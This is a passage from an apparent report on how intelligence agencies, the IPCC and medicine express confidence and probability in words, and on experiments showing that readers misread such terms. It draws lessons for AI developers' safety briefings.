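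An estimate's responsiveness to new evidence affects whether to wait for more tests. Suppose that a developer puts the chance that a new model has some dangerous capability at 20%, and that an approver would release it at that level. If another month of tests would leave the estimate at 20%, waiting would not change the decision. But if the tests would settle the question, there is a 20% chance that they would reveal the danger and the approver would stop the release. "Moderate confidence" could describe the estimate in either case.

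Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether professionals respond to these distinctions. In August 2016 they gave 223 people on a mid-career course at the National War College three scenarios: a hostage rescue, a drone strike, and restrictions on air travel after a reported terrorist plot. Each scenario gave one of two probabilities, chosen at random and 15 percentage points apart, such as 60% or 75% in the hostage case. The researchers also varied whether analysts had little or much reliable evidence, whether the analysts disagreed, and whether further work could substantially change their assessment. Respondents then rated four statements, such as whether decision-makers should approve the plan or gather more information.

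The probability and each of the three parts affected at least two of the four ratings. Probability, disagreement and responsiveness had statistically significant effects on support for action, while the effect of reliability fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Responsiveness had twice as large an effect on willingness to wait as on any other rating, as the researchers had predicted. The results gave only mixed support to their prediction that reliability and disagreement would matter most to the ethical and political ratings. In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online could also tell the three parts apart when they made their own political forecasts.

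This is good evidence that people can use the distinctions when a text spells them out. But the War College scenarios didn't include a version with a single "moderate confidence", so the experiment can't show how much the split improves decisions. The split also adds three sentences to every judgment, which is a drawback in a short briefing.

### One judgment, two confidence levels

In December 2016 President Obama asked James Clapper, who had signed ICD 203 the year before, for a full assessment of Russian interference in that year's election. The public version, ODNI's *Background to "Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections"* (2017), included a judgment that Vladimir Putin "aspired to help" Donald Trump's chances when possible. The CIA and FBI had high confidence in this judgment, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had moderate confidence. The text explained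 that confidence levels refer to evidence, reasoning and precedents, but it did not explain which of these led the agencies to different levels. The judgment also did not include a likelihood term.

The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) provided some of the explanation more than eight years later. The first draft had a single finding that Russia aimed to undermine faith in American democracy, damage Hillary Clinton and help Trump. At the only coordination meeting, everyone accepted "high confidence" for the first two aims. The NSA and a few other participants objected to it for the third, citing the limited sources, the lack of corroboration and the possibility of an alternative judgment. The drafters then made the third aim a separate judgment. Having to agree on a confidence level exposed the disagreement, so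 the scale was useful here even though the agencies never resolved their difference.

The CIA's reviewers sided with the NSA. The judgment relied mainly on one highly classified report, and the assessment's own annex defined high confidence as based on high-quality information "from multiple sources". The council's 2007 definition did not include those three words, so one excellent source could have been enough under it. Friedman and Zeckhauser would also accept a single source if it were decisive, just as a court may convict on one credible witness.

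This source was probably not decisive. The reviewers accepted the report as credible and thought the drafters' reading was the one most consistent with the raw intelligence. But a senior operations officer said of one key clause that "five people read it five ways", and the drafters had left out some credible reports suggesting that Putin was more ambivalent about who won. "Moderate" confidence therefore seems the better choice. The reviewers also called "moderate" more consistent with ICD 203, which is less convincing because the directive doesn't define the confidence levels.

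They nevertheless found the assessment more rigorous than most and praised its "clear statements of confidence levels" as part of that rigour. The drafters had stated their confidence clearly, even though it was too high on one point.

The review had a political setting. John Ratcliffe, Trump's CIA director, ordered it in May 2025 and, when it appeared, announced that the intelligence chiefs of 2016 had "manipulated intelligence". DiResta (2025) replied in *Retconning 'Russiagate'* that the reviewers had criticised the process but not disputed the conclusion. DiResta had earlier findings to defend, having led one of the research teams that analysed Russian social media activity for the Senate. Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee cited at least four investigations that had upheld the assessment, and quoted the reviewers' praise, in *Response to DNI Gabbard's Claims on Russian Election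 Interference in 2016* (HPSCI Minority, 2025). The Senate Intelligence Committee had earlier called the assessment's drafting and coordination an "impressive accomplishment".

The critics were right about what the review concluded, but the complaints in the review about process were serious. The CIA's main drafters had less than a week to write the assessment. Agency heads insisted on attaching a summary of the Steele dossier, a set of unverified allegations about Trump, despite objections from senior CIA staff.

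The reviewers proposed lowering the confidence of the disputed judgment by one step, and a public official presented this as proof of fraud. The reviewers noted that sceptical readers may reject a whole analysis if one judgment looks exaggerated. An AI developer that writes "high confidence" based on one evaluation risks having such readers reject the rest of its briefing too.

### "Low confidence" in the news

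In January 2025 the CIA announced that it assessed "with low confidence" that a research-related origin of the COVID-19 pandemic was more likely than a natural one. It added that both remained plausible. The announcement put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. ICD 203 forbids this in analytic reports, though a press statement may not count as one.

News reports treated the qualifier differently. The *New York Times* reported in its headline that the agency now favoured the lab leak theory, without mentioning confidence. The Associated Press headline mentioned low confidence in the agency's "own finding", which could suggest that the CIA didn't believe what it had announced. Neither headline was false, but a reader of the first could conclude that the CIA had solved the question, and a reader of the second that it had put out a guess.

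"Low confidence" did not make the opposite conclusion more likely either. In 2021 four agencies and the National Intelligence Council had judged, also with low confidence, that natural exposure was the more likely cause. A reader who takes "low confidence" to mean "probably false" would have to conclude that both explanations were probably false.

### How readers treat weakly supported claims

Experiments suggest that the headline writers' difficulty is common. Duke (*Probability and confidence*, 2023) gave participants descriptions of three overseas military operations, with a likelihood and a confidence level for each key judgment. Participants estimated the probability as a number, gave an interval around it, and decided whether to support or delay the operation. A reader who understood "low confidence" should give a wider interval and be more inclined to delay.

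Participants in the first two experiments, 275 and 796 people, didn't interpret confidence correctly in either respect. Printing numerical ranges helped them interpret the likelihood terms but not the confidence levels, even when the width of the ranges reflected the analyst's confidence. In a third experiment, with 510 people, Duke explained the sources of the analyst's uncertainty, and approval of the operations then matched the stated confidence more closely. This fits the War College results, in which professionals responded to plain descriptions of the evidence. It also supports the instruction in ICD 203 that analysts give the causes of their uncertainty, which seem to help readers more than the confidence level does.

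Weak evidence for a claim can even make readers less confident in it. In *The Expression and Interpretation of Uncertain Forensic Science Evidence*, Martire and colleagues (2013) had mock jurors read about a theft trial in which a forensic expert testified. The expert's evidence varied in strength and was expressed either as a verbal phrase or as a number. Participants who received weak evidence of guilt tended to become less convinced that the defendant was guilty, when it should have made them slightly more convinced. This "weak evidence effect" was clearest when the expert used words, and it appeared only for evidence that pointed towards guilt.

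One explanation is that jurors expect a prosecution expert to present strong evidence, so they take weak evidence as a sign that nothing better exists. That inference is reasonable only if investigators have searched hard. A mock trial is quite different from a release decision, but an approver may make the same mistake when a briefing reports "limited evidence" of a dangerous capability. If the evaluators found that evidence after looking for only one afternoon, it should make the approver more worried, but the wording may make them less worried.

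## How does the IPCC turn evidence and expert agreement into fixed terms?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its authors rate both the evidence for a finding and how much scientists agree on it. They use the two ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, and add a likelihood term only if they can support a probability. The IPCC has had a common procedure since 2010, though it leaves much to the authors' judgment. American intelligence agencies, by contrast, never agreed on how an analyst should arrive at "high confidence".

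### From evidence to a confidence level

Under the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. It is usually most robust when several independent lines of good evidence are consistent.

Authors then rate agreement across the scientific community as low, medium or high. A chapter team can't raise the rating by agreeing among themselves. The evidence and agreement ratings can differ widely. A finding based on only three small studies has limited evidence but high agreement if nobody disputes it. A finding based on dozens of good studies may have robust evidence and low agreement, because scientists dispute what the studies mean.

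The two ratings give nine combinations. The table shows what authors should report for each.

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | Confidence or probability if possible, otherwise the two ratings | Confidence or probability if possible, otherwise the two ratings | Confidence or probability |
| **Medium agreement** | No specific instruction | No specific instruction | Confidence or probability if possible, otherwise the two ratings |
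| **Low agreement** | The two ratings only | No specific instruction | Confidence or probability if possible, otherwise the two ratings |

The three combinations without a specific instruction include the middle of the grid, where findings probably often fall. In these cases, authors have to rely on the more general advice to assign a confidence level when they can.

The five confidence levels run from "very low" to "very high". Confidence should rise with better evidence and wider agreement, but there is no formula, and two teams can give different levels to the same combination of evidence and agreement. Authors should use "low" and "very low" only for matters of major concern, and explain why they included the finding. A summary with few low-confidence findings may therefore have left out many doubtful claims.

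Each key finding also needs what the note calls a traceable account, a passage in the chapter that describes the evidence, the agreement and the reasoning behind the rating. A reader should be able to look up why a finding has only medium confidence.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that authors write down their own assessments before discussing them, which would have exposed the disagreement behind "serious possibility" in 1951.

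### When authors can give a probability

How much authors should report depends on how much they can establish.

| What the authors can establish | What they should report |
|---|---|
| Very little, because the processes are poorly known or nobody can measure them | Evidence and agreement ratings |
| The direction of a change, or its rough order of magnitude | A confidence level if possible |
| A range for the change | A likelihood or probability for the range if possible, otherwise a confidence level |
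| The probability of an event or outcome | A likelihood term or a probability |
| A full probability distribution | A graph or a set of percentiles |

The probability can come from statistics, model results or a formal survey of experts. Authors can then use a term from the likelihood scale. The table includes three extra terms, marked with an asterisk, that the fourth assessment used occasionally and the note still permits.

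| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | Over 50%, up to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors should treat the terms' boundaries as "fuzzy", so they needn't argue over whether a chance is 65% or 67%. If they have enough information, giving a range such as 90–95% is better than using a term.

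They also can't use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. In that case they should report the evidence and agreement ratings instead.

IPCC authors normally use a likelihood term only when they have high or very high confidence in a finding, and they can then leave the confidence level out. If their confidence is lower, they have to state it. Readers who know this rule can therefore expect good evidence behind a "likely" that has no stated confidence level, which they can't assume in an American intelligence report.

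Authors can state a finding as fact, without a fixed term, if the evidence and understanding are overwhelming. They should also report unlikely outcomes with severe consequences, and give numbers for them where possible.

### One finding in two systems

The ranges on the IPCC scale are nested. Anything "very likely" is also "likely", because a chance of at least 90% is also at least 66%. The bands in ICD 203 overlap only at their edges.

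Suppose that several good models put the chance that a glacier will disappear by 2100 at 85%, and that specialists agree. An American analyst would write:

> The glacier will very likely disappear by 2100. We have high confidence in this judgment because several independent models support it.

An IPCC author would write:

> It is likely that the glacier will disappear by 2100.

In ICD 203, the American standard, "very likely" covers 80–95%. The IPCC author uses "likely" instead, because the IPCC's "very likely" starts at 90%. The author can omit the confidence level because it is high. An American reader applying ICD 203 would take "likely" to mean 55–80%, which is too low, and an IPCC author would take the American "very likely" to mean at least 90%, which is too high.

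If new research raised the chance to 97%, the American analyst would have to change the term to "almost certain", but the IPCC sentence would still be true. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to choose the wording that conveys the most information, so a careful team would change "likely" to "extremely likely". The definition of "likely" doesn't require this change, but if every team made it, "likely" would in practice mean about 66–90%, and the scale would work much like one with separate bands.

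Nested ranges suit authors who can defend a minimum but not a maximum. A set of models may show that a chance is at least 66% without showing that it is below 90%. But nested ranges make the authors' calibration harder to check. If 95 out of 100 "likely" judgments came true, analysts using ICD 203 would know they had been too cautious, because their term stops at 80%. IPCC authors with the same record would still be within their range, which extends to 100%.

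### How the rules changed between reports

The IPCC has three working groups, which cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change and ways to limit it. *Uncertainty* (O'Reilly, 2022) traces how they gradually came to use the same terms. In the first assessment, in 1990, only the physical science group used formal uncertainty language. The impacts group added confidence statements in the second assessment. The third, in 2001, was the first to have common guidance, but the group on limiting climate change didn't adopt it, and the other two adapted it chapter by chapter.

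All three groups used formal terms in the fourth assessment (2007) but chose different ones. The physical scientists mainly used likelihood, the impacts group combined likelihood with confidence, and the third group used only evidence and agreement.

Confidence levels also had numbers at that time. In its guidance for the fourth assessment, IPCC (2005) defined "high confidence" as about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct and "low confidence" as about 2 in 10. The guidance therefore had two probability scales, and a reader could reasonably wonder whether "likely" (over 66%) was a weaker claim than "high confidence" (about 80%) or a different kind of claim.

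In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's work. It recommended that authors explain how they reached their ratings and give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence. It also advised against using the confidence scale to assign subjective probabilities to vague outcomes. The IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010) says the new guidance addressed this last problem by keeping the names of the confidence levels and removing their numbers. "High confidence" therefore means about 80% in the 2007 reports but has no percentage in the later ones.

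The fifth and sixth assessments used the 2010 note. *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2017 proposal by members of the note's writing team to replace confidence with "scientific understanding", which would have five unranked categories: limited, emerging, medium, divergent and robust. This seems an improvement, because "divergent" would show readers that scientists disagree, while "low confidence" could mean either that they disagree or that few have studied the question. The sixth assessment kept the old confidence levels.

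The IPCC described human influence on the climate in stronger terms as the science advanced. In 1995 it wrote that the "balance of evidence" suggested a discernible human influence. In 2007 it said greenhouse gases from human activity had "very likely" caused most of the recent warming. By 2021 it stated the human influence on warming as fact, with no likelihood term.

### The seventh assessment and AI

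Work on the seventh assessment has begun, and the 2010 note was still the reference for confidence ratings in early 2026. IPCC's *Background material* (2026), which members of a steering committee wrote for two workshops that February, cites the note as the basis for confidence statements. The Panel had agreed in 2025 to hold the workshops. One was on methods of assessment, and its aims included recommending how systematic reviews could strengthen the treatment of uncertainty. IPCC (2026) announced that the recommendations would guide the next assessment's authors. A review of the organisation's general principles and procedures is also due.

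The committee members wrote that AI "cannot assign confidence or likelihood ratings", because this takes human judgment about the quality of evidence, the mechanisms involved and knowledge that experts may not have published yet. They presented this as a limit of how AI systems work that gradual improvement would not remove. They cited research in which general-purpose language models tended to be overconfident and specialised models had trouble with the reasoning behind IPCC ratings. That is evidence that those models did the job badly, but it doesn't show that no model could do it well. The IPCC has not endorsed the document.

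Chapter teams writing the first report in the new cycle, on cities, already have stricter rules on AI use than many organisations. They may use AI for tasks such as searching and translation if they document and check the results. They should not use it to write assessment text, draw scientific conclusions or create summaries, and each team must declare how it used AI.

### How authors use the terms

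IPCC authors have used the formal terms more over time, especially those for confidence. Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both*, found that the sharp rise in confidence terms in earlier reports continued in three special reports published after the fifth assessment, which covered 1.5°C of warming, land, and the oceans and ice. But Janzwood also notes earlier criticism that authors had applied the framework inconsistently and that the differences between its scales were unclear.

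Herrando-Pérez and colleagues counted 3,191 ratings in the fifth assessment's volume on physical science, 1,979 for confidence and 1,212 for likelihood. In the Summary for Policymakers, 59% of the confidence ratings were low to medium, and 58% of the likelihood ratings were "likely" or "unlikely". The median confidence level in the longer parts of the volume was "medium".

"Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments" concluded that the tone of the IPCC's 2013 physical science report was "remarkably conservative" given how strongly scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. It attributed this to the IPCC's own recommendations, the complexity of the research and exposure to political disputes.

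The count is useful, but it doesn't show that authors were too cautious. Scientists can agree that humans are warming the planet and still be unsure about rainfall in a particular region, and the count gives both kinds of finding equal weight. It also misses some of the most certain findings, because authors can state those as facts without a rating. For example, the volume's headline conclusion about what drives climate change had no ratings, so it wasn't counted. To test whether authors were too cautious, researchers would have to check how often the rated findings proved correct.

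The many "medium" ratings could still be a problem if authors choose "medium" by default, as American analysts seem to do with "moderate". In 2005 the IPCC warned its authors against overusing a middle category as a "safe" option. We can't tell from the number of "medium" ratings whether authors chose the label because it was accurate or because it seemed safe.

Governments also influence the wording. Delegates from the IPCC's 195 member countries approve each Summary for Policymakers line by line, and O'Reilly describes how some of them used the formal terms as a bargaining tool in 2021. Saudi Arabia's delegation objected to "unequivocally", and to "dominant" because it was not on the IPCC's scales. It also argued that "more than 50%" corresponded to "likely" rather than "very likely", although on the IPCC's scale a chance of more than 50% is only "more likely than not". Germany's delegation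 pushed for stronger wording, and asked why the authors had called a finding about warming over land "virtually certain" instead of stating it as fact.

O'Reilly suggests that authors may use more confidence terms partly because they expect such challenges from delegates. If so, the rise in these terms doesn't necessarily mean that authors are assessing uncertainty more carefully. But the scale did give the authors a published standard to cite when they defended their wording.

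### Does the label matter if the evidence is there?

One of critics' two main objections to the system is that confidence and likelihood overlap. Mastrandrea and colleagues apply confidence to "the validity of a finding" and tell authors not to treat it as a probability. But readers who see only "high confidence" will probably treat it as a likelihood, as with the 2007 Iran estimate, and until 2010 the IPCC itself equated "high confidence" with a probability of about 80%. Readers of IPCC reports often see a confidence level alone, because authors usually give either that or a likelihood.

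The IPCC's approach is easier to defend when no one can justify a numerical probability. If authors know from basic physics that a change will occur but can't calculate its probability, they can use "high confidence" to convey that the reasoning is sound without inventing a percentage. The approach works less well for a question such as whether a glacier will disappear by 2100, because a decision-maker needs odds and will have to guess them from the label.

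The other objection is that chapter teams apply the terms differently. For a finding with limited evidence and high agreement, one team could write "medium confidence", another "low confidence", and a third only the evidence and agreement ratings. All three would have followed the note. A reader who ranked findings from different chapters by their labels could easily put them in the wrong order.

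O'Reilly adds that the terms can affect what gets into a summary. Some research, such as detailed studies of how a single community behaves, is hard to rate on any of the scales, so authors are less likely to present it as a key finding. Summaries can also omit dangerous but poorly understood events. In the fourth assessment, authors left rapid ice-sheet flow out of their assessment of sea-level rise, and said so. Someone building a levee needs to know the high-end projections as well as the middle ones. The 2010 note's encouragement to report unlikely, severe outcomes was meant to reduce such omissions.

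The best reply to the complaint about inconsistent labels is that the traceable account matters more than the label. If two teams rate similar evidence differently, a specialist can read both accounts and check whether the difference is justified, which the labels alone would not allow. The IPCC also publishes reviewers' comments and the authors' responses, so outsiders can see who challenged a rating and how the authors answered.

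In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026) argue that authors often base confidence statements on expert judgment instead of a transparent process that others could repeat. Their preprint proposes a method but includes no new count of terms. For studies of how well past climate policies worked, they recommend basing ratings on systematic reviews, which search for and appraise all the relevant research by a stated procedure. Where no such review exists, they suggest intermediate steps. Michael Mastrandrea, first author of the IPCC's 2010 guidance note, co-wrote the preprint, so the criticism doesn't come only from outsiders.

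*Adapting the GRADE approach to guide the evidence assessment in IPCC reports*, an earlier proposal by Miersch and Minx, draws on GRADE, a method for rating medical evidence. Under GRADE, reviewers consider the risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecision and the chance that unfavourable studies were never published. Two teams could still disagree about the overall rating, but they would have to show which of the five factors they disagreed about. That would make the assessment more useful to a specialist, but it would do little for a minister who reads only the Summary for Policymakers and depends on the label "medium confidence" in brackets after a sentence.

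## Do readers take the words to mean what the tables say?

Most readers don't, at least when the table is somewhere else in the document. In experiments since 2009, people have usually taken "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the authors meant, and "very unlikely" a higher one. Printing the range next to the word helped more than anything else researchers tried, but many readers still gave a number outside the printed range.

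### Tests with IPCC sentences

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability its authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest probabilities that would fit. One group saw only the sentences. A second group also saw the IPCC's table and could reopen it with a click. The other two groups saw a percentage range next to each term. One of them saw the IPCC's own range, and the other saw a narrower range within it.

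| Term | IPCC range | Median estimate, no range in the sentence | Median estimate, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without the ranges, the median estimate was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Adding the ranges cut the share of estimates outside the IPCC's limits from 53% to 41%. Readers also noticed how wide the ranges were. The typical gap between a reader's lowest and highest values for "very likely" was 23 points with the IPCC's full range and 11 with the narrower one.

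Readers may have misunderstood the negative terms more often here than they would in a real report. To balance the set, the researchers turned four positive sentences into negative ones, and three of these had a double negative. One described it as very unlikely that heat waves would not become more frequent. Anyone who missed the "not" would have answered with a high number.

Budescu's group got similar results in 2012 from a nationally representative sample of Americans, according to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) gives the average estimates from that study as 54% for "likely" and 44% for "unlikely". The averages were only 10 points apart, although the IPCC leaves a gap of 33 points between the two terms. About 21% of estimates matched the IPCC's definitions when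 readers had no table, 19% when they had one, and 30% when the range was in the sentence, so the table alone did not help.

The largest study, published in 2014, used 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises the results from almost 11,000 responses. Participants read eight IPCC sentences, either with access to the table or with the ranges printed in the sentences. In all 25 samples, their estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. For "very likely", only 19% of estimates matched the IPCC's definition when readers had the table, compared with 37% when the range was in the sentence. For "very unlikely", the figures were 16% and 32%. The gains for "likely" and "unlikely" were smaller, from just under 40% to between 43% and 48%. Fordham University, where Budescu works, put the usual reading of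 "very likely" at around 70%. Estimates also differed less between languages when the ranges were in the sentences.

About 63% of the estimates for "very likely" were outside the range even when the sentence itself included "greater than 90%". Those readers had the definition in front of them, so they must have had some reason for their answers other than not knowing it. Some may not have been paying attention, and others may have given their own opinion of the claim instead of the authors'.

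### Disagreement between readers, and the pull towards 50%

These results combine two errors. Readers disagree with one another, and their average is also wrong.

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* summarises several literature reviews, which suggest that each person uses a word such as "likely" fairly consistently but that different people attach quite different numbers to it. One board member might take "likely" to mean at least 50% in every briefing, and another might take it to mean at least 75%. They could read briefings together for years without noticing the difference, because neither would have reason to doubt their own reading.

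The pull towards 50% is partly arithmetic. If a writer means 95%, a reader can guess at most 5 points too high but up to 95 points too low, so any scatter in the answers lowers the average. Averages therefore overstate the typical reader's error. Mother Jones gives the public's mean estimates as 62% for "very likely" and 41% for "very unlikely", while the median for "very likely" in the Illinois experiment was 86%. The samples differed, but scatter probably explains some of the gap. It can't explain all of the pull, since even the median for "very unlikely" was 33%. Readers also tend to discount what they are told, taking a statement as less extreme than its writer meant, according to Ho, Budescu and colleagues in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*.

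In a safety briefing, reading these words as closer to 50% than the tables say could make an approver either too cautious or not cautious enough. An approver who reads "very unlikely" as 30% will overestimate a small risk. But if the briefing warns that attackers will "very likely" get past a safeguard, an approver who reads that as 65% will underestimate the danger.

The tendency to read the terms as closer to 50% also varies between countries. Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013), in *Lost in translation?*, asked 110 psychology students in London and 84 in the Chinese province of Shandong what percentage best matched each of the IPCC's seven terms. The students saw no table and no sentences about climate. For the six terms other than the middle one, British answers were on average 32 points from 50%, and Chinese answers 20 points. The Chinese median was 70% for "very likely" and 50% for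 "likely", which the IPCC defines as at least 66%. Only 37% of the British students and 6% of the Chinese students ranked all seven terms in the IPCC's order.

A second study, with 80 people in London's Hyde Park and 105 in a park in Jinan, produced the same Chinese medians for those two terms, but the overall difference between the countries was smaller. This time British answers varied more than Chinese ones for the lowest terms. The researchers overheard one woman say she would give "exceptionally unlikely" a high number because "exceptionally" sounded so positive.

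Harris and colleagues also found that the IPCC's Chinese report mistranslated "unlikely" with a word that literally means "impossible". About half of the Chinese students read that word as 0%. The IPCC uses "unlikely" for chances of up to 33%, so a reader of the Chinese edition could have taken a one-in-three risk for no risk. The researchers used a better translation for their main comparison.

### Tables that few readers open

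Wintle and colleagues tested three ways of showing people the definitions in ICD 203. They recruited 924 members of the public, mostly Australians, and gave each eight sentences from American intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. One group got no definitions. The others got a link to the full table, a small box that appeared when they moved the mouse over the probability term, or the numerical range in brackets after the term.

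Participants gave a lowest, best and highest estimate for each sentence, and the researchers measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. Suppose a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, while ICD 203 defines it as 5–20%. The ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

| How readers could see the definition | Average overlap with ICD 203 | Best estimates within the official range |
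|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Box under the mouse | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link did little because few people used it. Only 47% of readers given the link opened the table, and on average they did so for two of the eight sentences. In the 2014 study of IPCC sentences, readers clicked on the table only one time in eight. Among people who opened the ICD 203 table, the overlap rose to 44%, still far below the result for brackets, but these readers answered most of the questions from memory or by guessing.

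An approver making a release decision may be more diligent than an online volunteer, but professionals can neglect the tables too. The former analyst who wrote in The Cipher Brief recalled that colleagues seldom checked the ICD 203 table even when writing the reports. The European Union's food safety agency, EFSA, recommends an adapted IPCC scale to its own scientists but also warns against relying on words alone. Its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* concludes that the research is unanimous on this point.

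Even readers who open the IPCC's table can misunderstand its nested ranges, for example by assuming that "likely" stops at 90%, where "very likely" begins. Wintle and colleagues cite another experiment by Harris's group in which readers' estimates were less drawn towards 50% when the range appeared as "66–100%" instead of ">66%", so writing out both ends of the range is an easy improvement. Nested ranges can't be the main problem, though, because a reader who makes this mistake will still choose a number between 66% and 90%, which doesn't explain an average of 54% for "likely".

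How well a scale matches ordinary usage seems to matter more than how its table is laid out. In Wintle's experiment, 59% of best estimates fell within the ICD 203 ranges even when readers saw no definitions, compared with 21% for the IPCC's ranges in the 2012 American study. This is partly because the ICD 203 range for "very likely" starts lower than the IPCC's. The readers also differed. Wintle's volunteers had already signed up to hear about a research project, and they put "likely" at 73% on average, much higher than the Americans did.

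### Severe outcomes and strong opinions

The probability that readers attach to a word can change with the sentence it appears in, and a fixed table doesn't account for this. Harris and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people gave a term a higher probability when it described a very bad outcome than when it described a more neutral one. People also considered how common the event was, so a "likely" snowfall may suggest a higher number in January than in April.

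In a safety briefing, an approver might therefore read "unlikely" as 15% if the outcome is a rude answer and as 30% if it is a working weapon. Kent worried about the reverse, that "improbable" would make a 30% chance of something important sound negligible. Both effects may be real, and because it is hard to predict which would be stronger for a particular reader, a writer can't correct for them by choosing a milder or stronger word.

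Vague descriptions of the event add to the confusion. In the Illinois experiment, readers took "likely" to mean a higher probability in a sentence about the "most extreme" hot nights and cold days than in one about a rise in sea level of at most 4 metres. Budescu and colleagues suspect this was partly because the first event was less clearly defined, although the two sentences differed in other ways. They recommend saying exactly what might happen before saying how probable it is. If a briefing calls "serious misuse" unlikely, two approvers can agree on the odds and still have different events in mind.

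Studies have found mixed evidence on whether readers' prior views affect how they interpret probability terms. Ho and colleagues note that in the 2012 American sample, people's readings of the IPCC's terms varied with their ideology, party and attitudes to the environment. The Illinois experiment found no consistent pattern of this kind, and neither did Wintle and colleagues. Wintle's participants read about foreign affairs, and only 3% of them were American. Climate change divides Americans along party lines, so readers in the 2012 study probably had more reason to resist what they read.

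An AI company's executives may also have a strong interest in what a briefing concludes. They can read "unlikely" as whatever number suits them, but a numerical range printed in the sentence leaves less room for this. In the 2012 study, such ranges helped readers regardless of their ideology.

### "Unlikely" and "a small chance"

Two phrases can stand for the same number and still lead people to different decisions. Readers who are told there is "a small chance" that a model will help a novice build a weapon think about how that could happen, while readers who are told it is "unlikely" think about why it won't. Psychologists call this property of a phrase its direction.

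Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which people decided whether to endorse a medical treatment. Almost three times as many endorsed it when told there was "some possibility" that it would work as when told its effectiveness was "quite uncertain", although a separate group had given the two phrases the same numerical probability. A table that defines both as, say, 30% would be accurate but would not remove this difference.

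This problem affects every scale that a developer might borrow. In ICD 203, every term for a chance below 45% emphasizes that the event may not happen. An evaluator reporting a 20% chance of a disaster has to call it "unlikely" or "very unlikely", and both phrases draw the approver's attention to the reasons for going ahead.

Negative terms also cause more disagreement among readers. In Wintle's experiment, the standard deviation of readers' best estimates was about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" but only 13 points for "likely" and "very likely". Michael Smithson, a co-author of the 2014 study, suggests in ANU's *Does language impact climate scepticism?* that readers are unsure how literally to take negative phrases because people often use them to soften bad news, as when they call a cruel person "not very kind". *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate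 science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) argues against such terms. The simplest alternative is to give the chance of the event itself, as in "a 10–20% chance that the model will help".

### "Rare" side effects of medicines

The European Union has five standard terms for how often a medicine causes a side effect. "Very common" means at least 1 user in 10, "common" means between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and "uncommon" means between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. "Rare" means between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and anything less frequent is "very rare".

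*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, covers 24 studies in which people put numbers on verbal terms, nine of them on the European terms. On average, people took "rare" to mean a 10% risk, which is 100 times the top of the official range and 1,000 times the bottom. The typical reader was probably less far off, because a few very high answers can greatly raise an average when the true figure is close to zero. But even someone who took "rare" to mean 1% would overestimate the risk at least tenfold.

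Such mistakes can affect people's health. A patient who thinks a "rare" reaction happens to 1 user in 10 may refuse a medicine they need.

The mistake is understandable, because people use "rare" in everyday life for things that happen far more often than once in 1,000 times. People who assess catastrophic risks need words that separate 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000, though few others do, and ICD 203 has no terms for probabilities below 1%. If a developer filled the gap by defining "rare" as 1 in 10,000, its approvers would probably overestimate the risk. Although that error is on the cautious side, an approver who reads both "rare" and "very unlikely" as about 10% can't tell from those words which of two models is more dangerous.

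### Do experts read the words better?

Experts don't seem to agree on what the words mean much more than other people do. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports a study in Scotland that compared professional avalanche forecasters with the people who use their forecasts. The two groups' average readings were close, but 10 of the 19 forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one took "triggering is likely" to mean that 8 slopes out of 100 would avalanche. This may be because a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche seems high to a person who would be standing on the slope. An evaluator who studies catastrophic risks might likewise call a 10% chance "likely" because it is alarming.

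Training doesn't necessarily make people interpret these words consistently. Wintle and colleagues cite research on weather forecasters who had learned to associate particular words with particular numbers. Their readings varied as much as other people's when the context changed.

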